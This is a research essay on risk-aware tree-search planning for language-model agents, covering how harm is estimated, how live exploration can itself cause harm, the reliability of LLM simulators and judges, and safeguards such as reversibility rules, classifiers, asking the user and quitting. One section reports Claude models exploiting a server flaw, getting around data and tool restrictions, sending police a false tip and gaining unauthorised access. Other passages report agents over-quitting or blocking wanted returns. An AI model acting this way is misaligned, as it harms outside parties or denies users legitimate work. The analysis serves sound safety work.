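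Averaging the ratings can also hide a warning. If 19 of 20 ratings for a state are successes and one is a failure because of a perceived danger, the score is 0.95. CVaR at 10% would average the worst two ratings and give 0.5. The warning may be wrong, but a planner that keeps only the average can't check it.

Best-first search adds another problem because it compares states, not the paths that lead to them. An agent might delete somebody's backups to make room and then complete its task. The judge used by Koh and colleagues is given the earlier actions, but its three possible answers cover only task success, so the final state can still score 1.

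GATS's world model can leave out a risk before the search begins. GATS always predicts an action's most frequent logged effect, so if one of ten logged deletions lost data, it predicts every time that a deletion will lose nothing. It also gives this prediction a confidence of 1, because confidence depends only on the number of logged deletions, not on whether their effects agree. A planner that sampled outcomes would find the loss with enough runs, but GATS never would, because its world model treats the safe outcome as certain.

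It also merges action sequences that lead to the same state. This saves computation, but as with harm budgets, the planner loses the record of how much harm each sequence did unless the state includes it.

GATS succeeded on all 100 synthetic tasks, compared with 92% for LATS and 64% for ReAct. It made no language-model calls during planning, while LATS made about 37 per task. But written rules covered every action in these tasks, and Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that this favours GATS. Many of the tasks include irreversible mistakes, but these score 0 only because they block the goal, so an irreversible action that hurts somebody else and leaves the goal within reach does not lower the planner's score.

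### Exploring a branch performs its actions

GATS explores in a model. In a live environment, the search itself can cause harm, whatever rule it uses to combine estimates. UCT tries every available action at a decision point before it repeats any, so the disk agent would delete the directory to find out what deletion leads to, at an expected harm of 1.4. A worst-case backup would steer the agent away from deletion only after the directory was gone.

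LATS and the search by Koh and colleagues both perform sampled actions before scoring them. With the settings Koh and colleagues used, their algorithm can perform five actions from each of 19 states, or 95 in total, to find a plan of at most five actions. If every action had a 0.1% chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 9.1% for the search and 0.5% for the plan alone. More search normally improves a planner's estimates, but here it also increases the risk of doing harm during the search.

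Both planners rely on being able to return to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues point out that in many language tasks the planner can do this by restoring the earlier text. But restoring the text doesn't bring back a deleted directory or recall a sent message. They list the need to revert as one of the method's two main limitations, though they argue that many real applications allow reverting, including programming and web search.

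In WebShop, a run can end in a purchase, and LATS makes up to 30 runs per task. As many as 29 wrong purchases do no harm there because the shop is simulated, but an agent in a real shop would have to cancel each unwanted order. If the shop refused 5% of cancellations, 20 trial orders would leave the user with at least one unwanted item 64% of the time. A planner that relies on undoing its actions should include the risk of a failed undo when it estimates the harm of exploring.

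The planner of Koh and colleagues returns to an earlier state by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led there. This works in the benchmark because it runs on copies of websites. A live site usually cannot be reset, and repeating the actions can repeat their effects. If the second action in a plan sends a message, the planner sends it again every time it returns to a later point in the plan.

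Koh and colleagues write that real use would require restricting the search to actions that aren't destructive. They suggest training a classifier to recognise destructive actions, writing rules for particular sites, searching in a world model, or building the constraint into the value function. In their own algorithm, the value function scores a state only after the agent has performed the action that leads to it, so its estimate of harm would come too late to stop that action.

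### WebOperator's checks before and after an action

WebOperator estimates progress in advance, so it can postpone actions that look dangerous. It classifies an action as destructive if the action changes lasting data, such as server records or browser cookies. Scrolling and opening a menu count as safe.

A rule designed for speed checks each action before the agent takes it. The rule flags pressing Enter in a form and clicking a button, unless the button's label suggests something harmless, such as "back" or "search". It doesn't flag clicks on links. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive, and the rest were false alarms. This figure doesn't measure the share of destructive actions that the rule misses, which matters more for safety.

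After the action, WebOperator checks the browser's network traffic. A GET request normally fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the traffic shows a change, the planner discards all earlier states and makes the current one the root of its tree. This keeps the search from planning around a state that no longer exists, but it doesn't reverse the change. The test is imperfect, because some sites delete things through GET requests and some harmless searches use POST.

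To return to an earlier state, WebOperator jumps to the nearest page that it can reload from its address, then repeats only the remaining steps. It does this in a second browser tab and checks each page against a stored snapshot, comparing the element that the agent used and the elements around it. If a page doesn't match, it closes the tab and picks another action. Dihan and colleagues call this speculative backtracking.

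The paper describes replaying actions in a second tab as a reliable backup for cases where the other two checks miss a destructive action. The replay does protect the search from acting on an outdated page. But both tabs use the same server, so replaying a destructive action that both checks missed performs it again. In the pseudocode, the first comparison also comes after the first replayed action.

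The planner takes safe actions first. When none remain, it takes the destructive action with the highest progress score. Some tasks, such as placing an order, can't be completed without a destructive action. For the disk agent, deleting and archiving are both labeled destructive, so the planner chooses between them by progress score alone.

The pseudocode also drops the preference for safe actions when the queue holds more than four actions, or more than one destructive action. It then takes the action at the front, which can be destructive if the queue is ordered by reward, as it seems to be. Each step can add up to three actions, so the queue can exceed four from the second step onwards. This is worth testing for if a builder wants destructive actions to wait.

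### What the WebOperator results measure

WebOperator solved 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o and 20 search steps per task. With 5, 10 and 15 steps, it solved 24.4%, 42.7% and 48.4%. The best earlier tree search in the comparison, WebPilot, solved 37.2%. The best other agent of any kind, ScribeAgent, doesn't use tree search and solved 53.0%, about 13 fewer tasks than WebOperator.

Dihan and colleagues also added the parts of the planner one at a time on a set of 155 tasks:

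| Version | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 74 | 47.7% |
| With limits on available actions and checks for invalid ones | 83 | 53.5% |
| With several varied candidates per step | 85 | 54.8% |
| With plain tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| With handling of destructive actions and reloadable pages | 80 | 51.6% |
| With the rule for choosing between types of action | 91 | 58.7% |
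| With speculative backtracking | 93 | 60.0% |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. The full planner solved eight more tasks than the version without search, though some of that difference may be due to chance. Handling destructive actions did not by itself change the number of tasks solved, but the later gains may depend on it.

All of these numbers measure whether the agent finished its task, not what unwanted changes it made along the way, so an assessor can't use them to tell whether the checks reduced harm. Researchers could easily count unwanted changes on a benchmark that runs its own copies of websites, by comparing how the server's data changed during each run with the changes the task required.

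Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on real websites, including Amazon and Booking. It solved 63.6% of 129 tasks, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. Checks before an action are more important on such sites because nobody can inspect the server's data afterwards.

### Trial actions that reached real sites

Agents' experiments have reached real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

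Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing through a web form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

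These cases are evidence about what happens when an agent tries actions on live sites, and a tree search would try more actions. Anthropic doesn't mention tree search in its summary of the cases, though, and a model that invents practice tasks isn't necessarily comparing branches.

WebOperator's pre-action rule would have allowed an anonymous tip on the police form, because it never flags anything when the user isn't logged in. Its check on network traffic would probably have detected the submission, but only after the police had received it.

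A planner can also be wrong about whether its environment is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions.

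Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately allowed internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. These runs tested hacking ability, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But a tree search relies at every branch on the assumption that its actions are only simulated, and the builder should enforce that assumption outside the agent, for example by blocking the network.

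### Planners that constrain harm

A planner can keep harmful trials out of its search by filtering actions before they enter the tree. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) describes an MCTS planner that does this. A language model reads the task and proposes constraints, and a separate program checks every candidate action against them. The planner adds only the actions that pass, so it can't explore the others.

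This kind of filter judges one action at a time, so it lets risk build up over a long plan, as any limit on single steps does. It also depends on someone thinking of the right constraint. The instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also a list of constraints, omitted the relevant one.

Other work uses tree search with safety scores to produce training material. *VisuoAlign* (2025) adds a safety score to a task score using fixed weights and averages the result, so it has the same problems as a fixed penalty. *COMPASS* (2026) searches for multi-step attacks on agents that look things up online, then uses those attacks to train safer agents. Both methods may make a model more careful, but they don't give it a harm estimate to back up through a search tree when it acts.

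None of these language-model planners stores a separate estimate of harm and propagates it through the tree, as CC-POMCP and T-UCT do. It is unclear how many other planners do. LATS could keep a second running average for harm with a few more lines of code. But a planner would also need a reliable estimate of how much harm an action would do, such as deleting a particular directory or sending a particular message, before taking it, and the systems above have no source for one.

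### Explicit search and planning in reasoning

It is also unclear how many of the agents in use in 2026 run an explicit tree search. The published results give builders some reason to avoid it. Koh and colleagues estimate that their search can need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search. With five actions per point and up to 50 runs, LATS used about 173,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each HotPotQA question it answered correctly.

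Methods that use less computation than tree search can do as well or better. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) describes an agent that learns from its earlier attempts instead of searching a tree. With the same underlying model, it outperformed the search by Koh and colleagues on VisualWebArena while using far fewer tokens. Most of these comparisons use GPT-4o or older models, so they are a poor guide to how much search would help the much stronger models of late 2026.

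An agent without a search tree can still plan by comparing courses of action in its written reasoning, or in computation that it never writes down. An assessor then has no stored branch values or backup rule to inspect in the code. Even if the written reasoning includes a 1% chance of data loss, the assessor can't tell how much that estimate affected the choice, or whether the model also evaluated dangers that it didn't write down.

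The assessor can test the agent's behaviour instead. One method is to give the agent the disk choice with stated probabilities, add an alternative whose harm is certain, and raise that harm until the agent prefers to delete. The switch would come at 1.4 for an agent that averages, 14 for one that uses whole-run CVaR at 10%, 50 for step-by-step CVaR and 100 for the worst case. If the lost data become a hundred times as valuable, each switching point should rise a hundredfold. An agent whose switching point doesn't move is probably reacting to the chance of loss and ignoring its size.

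Several rules can produce the same switching point, so the assessor also needs to vary the probabilities and the number of steps. Comparing a version of the task that has one fork with a version that has two, at the same overall chance of loss, would distinguish whole-run CVaR from step-by-step CVaR. In an agent with explicit search, the test can also reveal choices that don't match the documented backup. But a model may respond differently to stated odds than to risks it has to judge for itself in a real directory, so the assessor should repeat the test in a sandbox where the agent isn't told the odds.

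## Language models as simulators and judges of harm

A planner that simulates a deletion instead of performing it can't lose the data during its search. But its risk estimate depends on a language model to predict what each action would do, and often on a second call to the same model to judge how bad that would be. The estimate can be wrong because the simulator predicts the wrong outcome, the judge misrates how harmful an outcome is, or either one gets the probability wrong.

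The backup rules react differently to these errors. For the disk agent's deletion:

| Error | Expected harm | Failure probability | Whole-run CVaR at 10% | Step-by-step CVaR at 10% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4% | 14 | 50 | 100 |
| Simulator never predicts data loss | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge rates lost data at 10 instead of 100 | 0.14 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 5 | 10 |
| Both loss rates are half the true ones | 0.7 | 0.7% | 7 | 25 | 100 |

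If the judge misrates the harm of lost data but still counts it as a failure, the failure probability doesn't change. The worst case doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is, so a wrong probability doesn't affect it. But no decision rule can make up for an outcome that the simulator leaves out.

### What an agent learns from simulating its own actions

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested such simulations in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, the planner chose among four actions. Usually one was the best, two were possible but worse, and one was impossible, such as taking an object from a shelf that the agent had already left. A language model wrote a note for each action predicting its result, then rated the actions from 1 to 9 with the notes in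 view. A conventional planning program computed the correct choice for every decision.

Chen and Chen kept the planner fixed and changed only the notes. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Note on each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length (placebo) | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
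| Own predictions, shuffled among the actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The models clearly used the notes, since true results helped and shuffled predictions hurt, but their own predictions helped no more than the placebo. Llama described 86% of impossible actions as successful. Qwen and Gemma made this mistake about a quarter of the time, but their correct warnings came mostly when the model already rated the impossible action low. Qwen's simulations flagged the impossible action in 84% of the decisions where its ratings already put it last, and in 62% of the others.

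True results raised accuracy most, by 18 to 21 points, when the best action was to look somewhere new. In these cases, the models' own predictions changed accuracy by −3 to +2 points. Similarly, imagining a deletion doesn't show the disk agent whether the directory is in use, but the agent can check which programs have files open there.

Simulation looks much better over complete games, but most of Qwen's gain came from repeating information it already had. Qwen solved 81.3% of 134 games when it rated actions without notes, 90.3% with notes giving its own predictions, and 88.8% with notes giving the true results. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised the figure to 87.3%. Gemma's predictions raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it solved 77.6% of games when it took its first choice of action without rating alternatives.

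A planner's success rate is therefore weak evidence that its simulator is accurate. An assessor could run the same comparison on harm estimates, using true outcomes recorded in a sandbox. However, ALFWorld measures efficiency rather than harm. These models are also small by late 2026 standards, so larger ones may simulate better.

### World models written as programs

A language model can also write a complete model of a situation, with states, actions and transition probabilities, for an ordinary search to explore. This suits risk-averse planning because the backup can use explicit probabilities. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to do this for games and more open-ended situations.

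For nine games with a reference model, 134 of the 135 generated models passed a strict consistency check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Agreement averaged 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the differences may be harmless, because the score also penalises a model for splitting one state into two. Others changed the problem, as in one game where Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that the description ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states.

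In the open-ended situations, most of the language models left things out rather than adding them. They also differed in whether they included chance. Claude Opus 5 included random outcomes in 10 of its 11 valid models, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 11. In a model without chance, deletion either always loses the data or never does. Expected harm, both kinds of CVaR and the worst case are then equal, so choosing a cautious backup rule has no effect.

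Step-by-step CVaR can also score the same danger differently depending on how many forks a generated model uses. When Djaffal and colleagues sent identical requests three times, only 4 of 45 combinations of game and language model matched the reference every time. Adding the country's name to a scenario changed the structure that most of the language models produced, although this test used one sample per version. A builder who uses step-by-step CVaR should generate the model several times and check whether the score changes.

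In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model recordings of Atari games and had it write a Python program to simulate each game. To test a program, they held one action for 8 frames (16 in Skiing) in both the simulation and the real game, and counted the prediction as correct only if the player ended up in exactly the same position. Averaged over five planners, the programs were right 91% of the time in Assault, 34% in Alien, 27% in Skiing and 19% in Montezuma's Revenge.

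These averages hide large differences between actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, with one of the planners, the program correctly predicted the result of standing still 99% of the time, of moving left or right about half the time, and of moving down never. A simulator with a good average can therefore still be useless for the action that matters. For the actions this planner chose, accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programs. Both methods still reached five of the game's eight goals.

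The Mind-Studio programs are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always produces the same simulated result. Dong and colleagues point out that an action can look safe in the preview and still fail, because enemies in the real game move and reappear at random. Like GATS, such a program can't reveal a rare loss, however often the planner runs it. The builder could make the program draw outcomes at random, but would then need another source for realistic probabilities.

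### How well language models rate harm

Language models are fairly consistent at ranking hazards that someone has already named. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 separately rated the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Three people also compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their majority view matched the models' ordering in 28. The two hazards in each pair always came from different severity levels, so the check didn't include the closest comparisons.

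A planner that averages harms needs ratings proportional to their severity, not just a correct ranking. On a scale from 1 to 10, the worst disaster counts for only ten times as much as the mildest harm. Suppose a judge rates the loss of an old log a 2 and the loss of a hospital's only patient records a 10. A 5% risk to the log then has the same expected harm as a 1% risk to the records. The builder has to convert the ratings into realistic amounts of harm before the search averages them.

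Judging a proposed action is harder than ranking named hazards. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or deleting an account, have significant or irreversible consequences. GPT-4o recognised between 24% and 55% of the high-risk actions, depending on the test set and on whether it saw a screenshot or text. Models with extended reasoning were more accurate overall but tended to miss more of the high-risk ones.

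More recent models do better on ordinary actions but still often misjudge actions when a task contains a hidden hazard. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), models classified 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest overall accuracy, 79.9%, and made no mistakes on actions from ordinary tasks. Some actions came from tasks with an added hazard, such as clearing YouTube entries from a browsing history that also contained entries the agent should keep. On these, Gemini was right 50% of the time, and GPT 5.1, the best model, was right 57% of the time.

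Sometimes no single step looks harmful. In an example from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Given only one page, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash couldn't on average tell harmful tasks from safe ones, but it separated them almost perfectly when given all the pages together.

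A search that rates each state from its latest screen would therefore rate every step of this plan as safe. The judge needs the facts from the whole path, and where those facts appear in its input matters. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took the harmful action in 78% of tasks when nobody stated the danger, 58% when an email on the screen stated it, and 8% when the same sentence was in the user's instruction. This suggests that a planner should collect relevant facts as it goes and put them in the judge's instructions, instead of relying on the judge to find them in old screenshots.

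Zhou and colleagues also compared models' judgements of actions with their behaviour as agents. When asked about the relevant pages, models with extended reasoning recommended stopping in 90–97% of harmful tasks and in 9–15% of safe versions. As agents, the same models carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and they had recommended stopping in 81–89% of those. This supports explicit search, because a planner that stores the judge's answer can enforce it. But asking for the judgement just before the final click reduced harmful actions by only 5 to 12 percentage points. At that stage, the agents seldom used facts from earlier screens.

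Models also miss risks altogether. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), about 20% of frontier models' outputs showed no awareness of risk in scenarios with no safe way to finish the task, and 64–77% of those outputs ended in an unsafe action.

### How far to trust a stated probability

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if harms that it rates at 1% happen about one time in a hundred. The evidence on calibration is the thinnest of the three, because the judges in WebGuard, OSGuard and SEAM give labels instead of probabilities. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on multiple-choice questions, which found that language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated but still help to predict which answers are correct. Such probabilities may be good enough for ranking actions by risk, but not for checking whether an action's risk is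 below a 1% limit. An error of two percentage points hardly matters for an event with a 50% chance, but it can make a 3% risk look like 1%.

Some rating scales also mix probability with severity. Bonagiri and colleagues used ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Its safety scale runs from 0 to 3, with 3 the safest. A likely mild harm and a possible severe harm both score 1, so a planner that backs up this score can't distinguish them. A planner needs separate numbers for the probability and severity of a harm to use any of the risk measures in the table above.

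If a language model describes data loss in 3 of 1,000 simulated deletions, that rate measures how often the model writes about data loss, which may differ from how often real deletions cause it. The agent's builder can correct the estimate using records of real deletions, but if the harm is rare, this takes thousands of records.

### When the simulator and the judge share a mistake

Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and the judge misses 20% of harmful steps. If the misses are independent, the judge has a $0.2^3=0.8\%$ chance of missing all three. But if all three misses come from one error, such as treating a live directory as a backup copy, the judge misses either every step or none, so the chance of missing all three is 20%.

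The misses don't have to be completely shared to cause trouble. Say the judge misunderstands the whole plan 10% of the time, and otherwise misses each step with probability 1/9. It still misses 20% of harmful steps overall, but it misses all three with probability

$$0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac19\right)^3\approx10.1\%$$

That is about 13 times the figure for independent misses. If each step is harmful on its own, the comparison reverses, as it did for deletions with a shared cause of failure. The judge misses at least one step 48.8% of the time when its misses are independent and 20% of the time when they are fully shared.

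Asking the same model again removes only the random part of its error. If any two ratings have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ ratings are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 ratings are worth about 4, and no number of ratings is worth more than 5.

This also defeats the usual confidence bounds. A planner that gets 299 "safe" ratings and treats them as independent runs would conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. But suppose one plan in ten is harmful, the judge never flags a harmless plan, and it misunderstands 20% of harmful plans in the same way every time. Among plans with 299 "safe" ratings, the share that is harmful is

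$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9}\approx2.2\%$$

The bound correctly limits how often this judge would call the plan harmful, but this is different from the chance that the plan causes harm, and more ratings from the judge wouldn't change that. A search that favours plans with good ratings will also tend to find plans that the judge wrongly rates as safe.

A second model helps if it has information that the first lacks. In ALFWorld, simulations written by Qwen raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, but they didn't help Gemma, which was already about as good as Qwen at recognising impossible actions. Simulations written by Llama made both larger models worse.

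Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used Gemini to check the actions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent completed 17 of 45 tasks unsafely without the check and 15 with it. They conclude that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for judges to recognise. High agreement between models, such as the 0.94 in *CAPSafe*, could therefore reflect shared accuracy or shared errors. Only by comparing the models' judgments with people's judgments or real outcomes can researchers distinguish the two.

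### Rules, classifiers, questions and stopping

Four kinds of safeguard can limit the damage from these errors. They act at different points in a search and rely on different information:

| Safeguard | Where a planner can use it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about reversibility (POLAR) | Before an action enters the tree, and again before the agent performs it | Relations between tools, written by people |
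| Classifier of risky actions (WebGuard) | Before an action enters the tree, or as part of a leaf estimate | Labelled examples from real websites |
| Asking the user | After the search, before the agent performs the chosen action | What the user knows |
| Stopping when unsure | As an extra action at every decision point | The agent's own judgement |

#### Rules about reversibility

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks tool calls the agent probably couldn't undo. People write down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial one such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible action or an effect outside the system scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. For the disk agent, such rules would allow archiving and block deletion.

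POLAR makes no language-model calls when it checks an action, so it doesn't inherit the model's misunderstanding of the situation. The people who wrote it can still make mistakes, and if they forget a side effect, it can wrongly approve an action. Scoring by the weakest step also ignores accumulation, so twenty cancellations with a fee score the same as one.

Screening actions for harm can greatly reduce the useful work an agent completes. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. It raised the reward for four of six models at the airline but lowered it for five of six at the shop, where gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. At the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have wanted.

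It is also unclear whether the detailed rules help. In a separate test of one model in the airline setting, a version that blocked almost every change raised the reward by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

#### Classifiers and questions to the user

Zheng and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of their labelled data. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised rose from 20% to 76%. It recognised 67% of them on kinds of website missing from the training data. They consider even 95% too low where mistakes have serious consequences, because one risky action in 20 would still get through.

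The classifier also raises false alarms. It can label filling in a passport application as high-risk, although only submitting the form has consequences. If a planner pruned every flagged action during the search, it would never reach the final step, where the user could decide. Zheng and colleagues instead have the agent pause before a flagged action so that the user can approve, reject or change it.

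A user may know whether anyone needs the data, which the planner can't learn by resampling. But the agent can't ask the user about every branch of the search, so it should ask only about the action it has chosen. The question also has to include the relevant facts, because a user who sees only "Confirm the spa booking?" will probably say yes.

Each question pauses the task until the user answers, and the number of questions depends heavily on the risk threshold. An agent that paused for both low-risk and high-risk actions would stop at about two-thirds of the actions in the WebGuard data, while one that paused only for high-risk actions would stop at just over a fifth. Everyday browsing would probably trigger fewer pauses, because the annotators looked specifically for actions that change something.

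#### Stopping when unsure

Bonagiri and colleagues tested the simplest safeguard, an instruction to quit. They told agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or if they lacked the information to act safely. Agents were not to quit if a safe action was available or if they could safely find out more first. Twelve models each attempted 144 risky tasks in ToolEmu. On average, the instruction raised safety by 0.40 on the scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness, on a similar scale, by only 0.03. Telling agents only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

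The small average loss of helpfulness is somewhat misleading, because several open-weight models almost never quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. GPT-4o quit 58% of tasks and lost 0.31 points of helpfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet quit more often, on 72% of tasks, but lost only 0.015 points, so the helpfulness score doesn't measure how many tasks the agent left unfinished.

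The safety figures could also be wrong because Qwen3-32B both simulated the tools and scored the results, so it could overlook the same harm in both roles. ToolEmu reduces this problem by giving the scorer a list of the risky outcomes and actions for each task, a list that a planner in real use wouldn't have.

All the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and risky, so the study can't measure how often an agent would abandon a safe one. The SEAM tests are more informative because each harmful task has a nearly identical safe version. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, but it finished only 78% of the safe versions. GPT-6.1-sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, took the harmful action in 3.6% of tasks and finished 84% of the safe versions. Most of the less cautious models finished over 90% of them.

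A tree search can reduce this drawback by comparing stopping with the other actions instead of treating it as a last resort outside the plan. Stopping needs its own harm estimate, since an agent that quits halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. For the disk agent, the search would compare deleting, archiving, stopping, and first checking whether the directory is in use. The check takes little effort and gives the agent information from outside the model, so the agent would need to stop only if the result left it with no other acceptable action.
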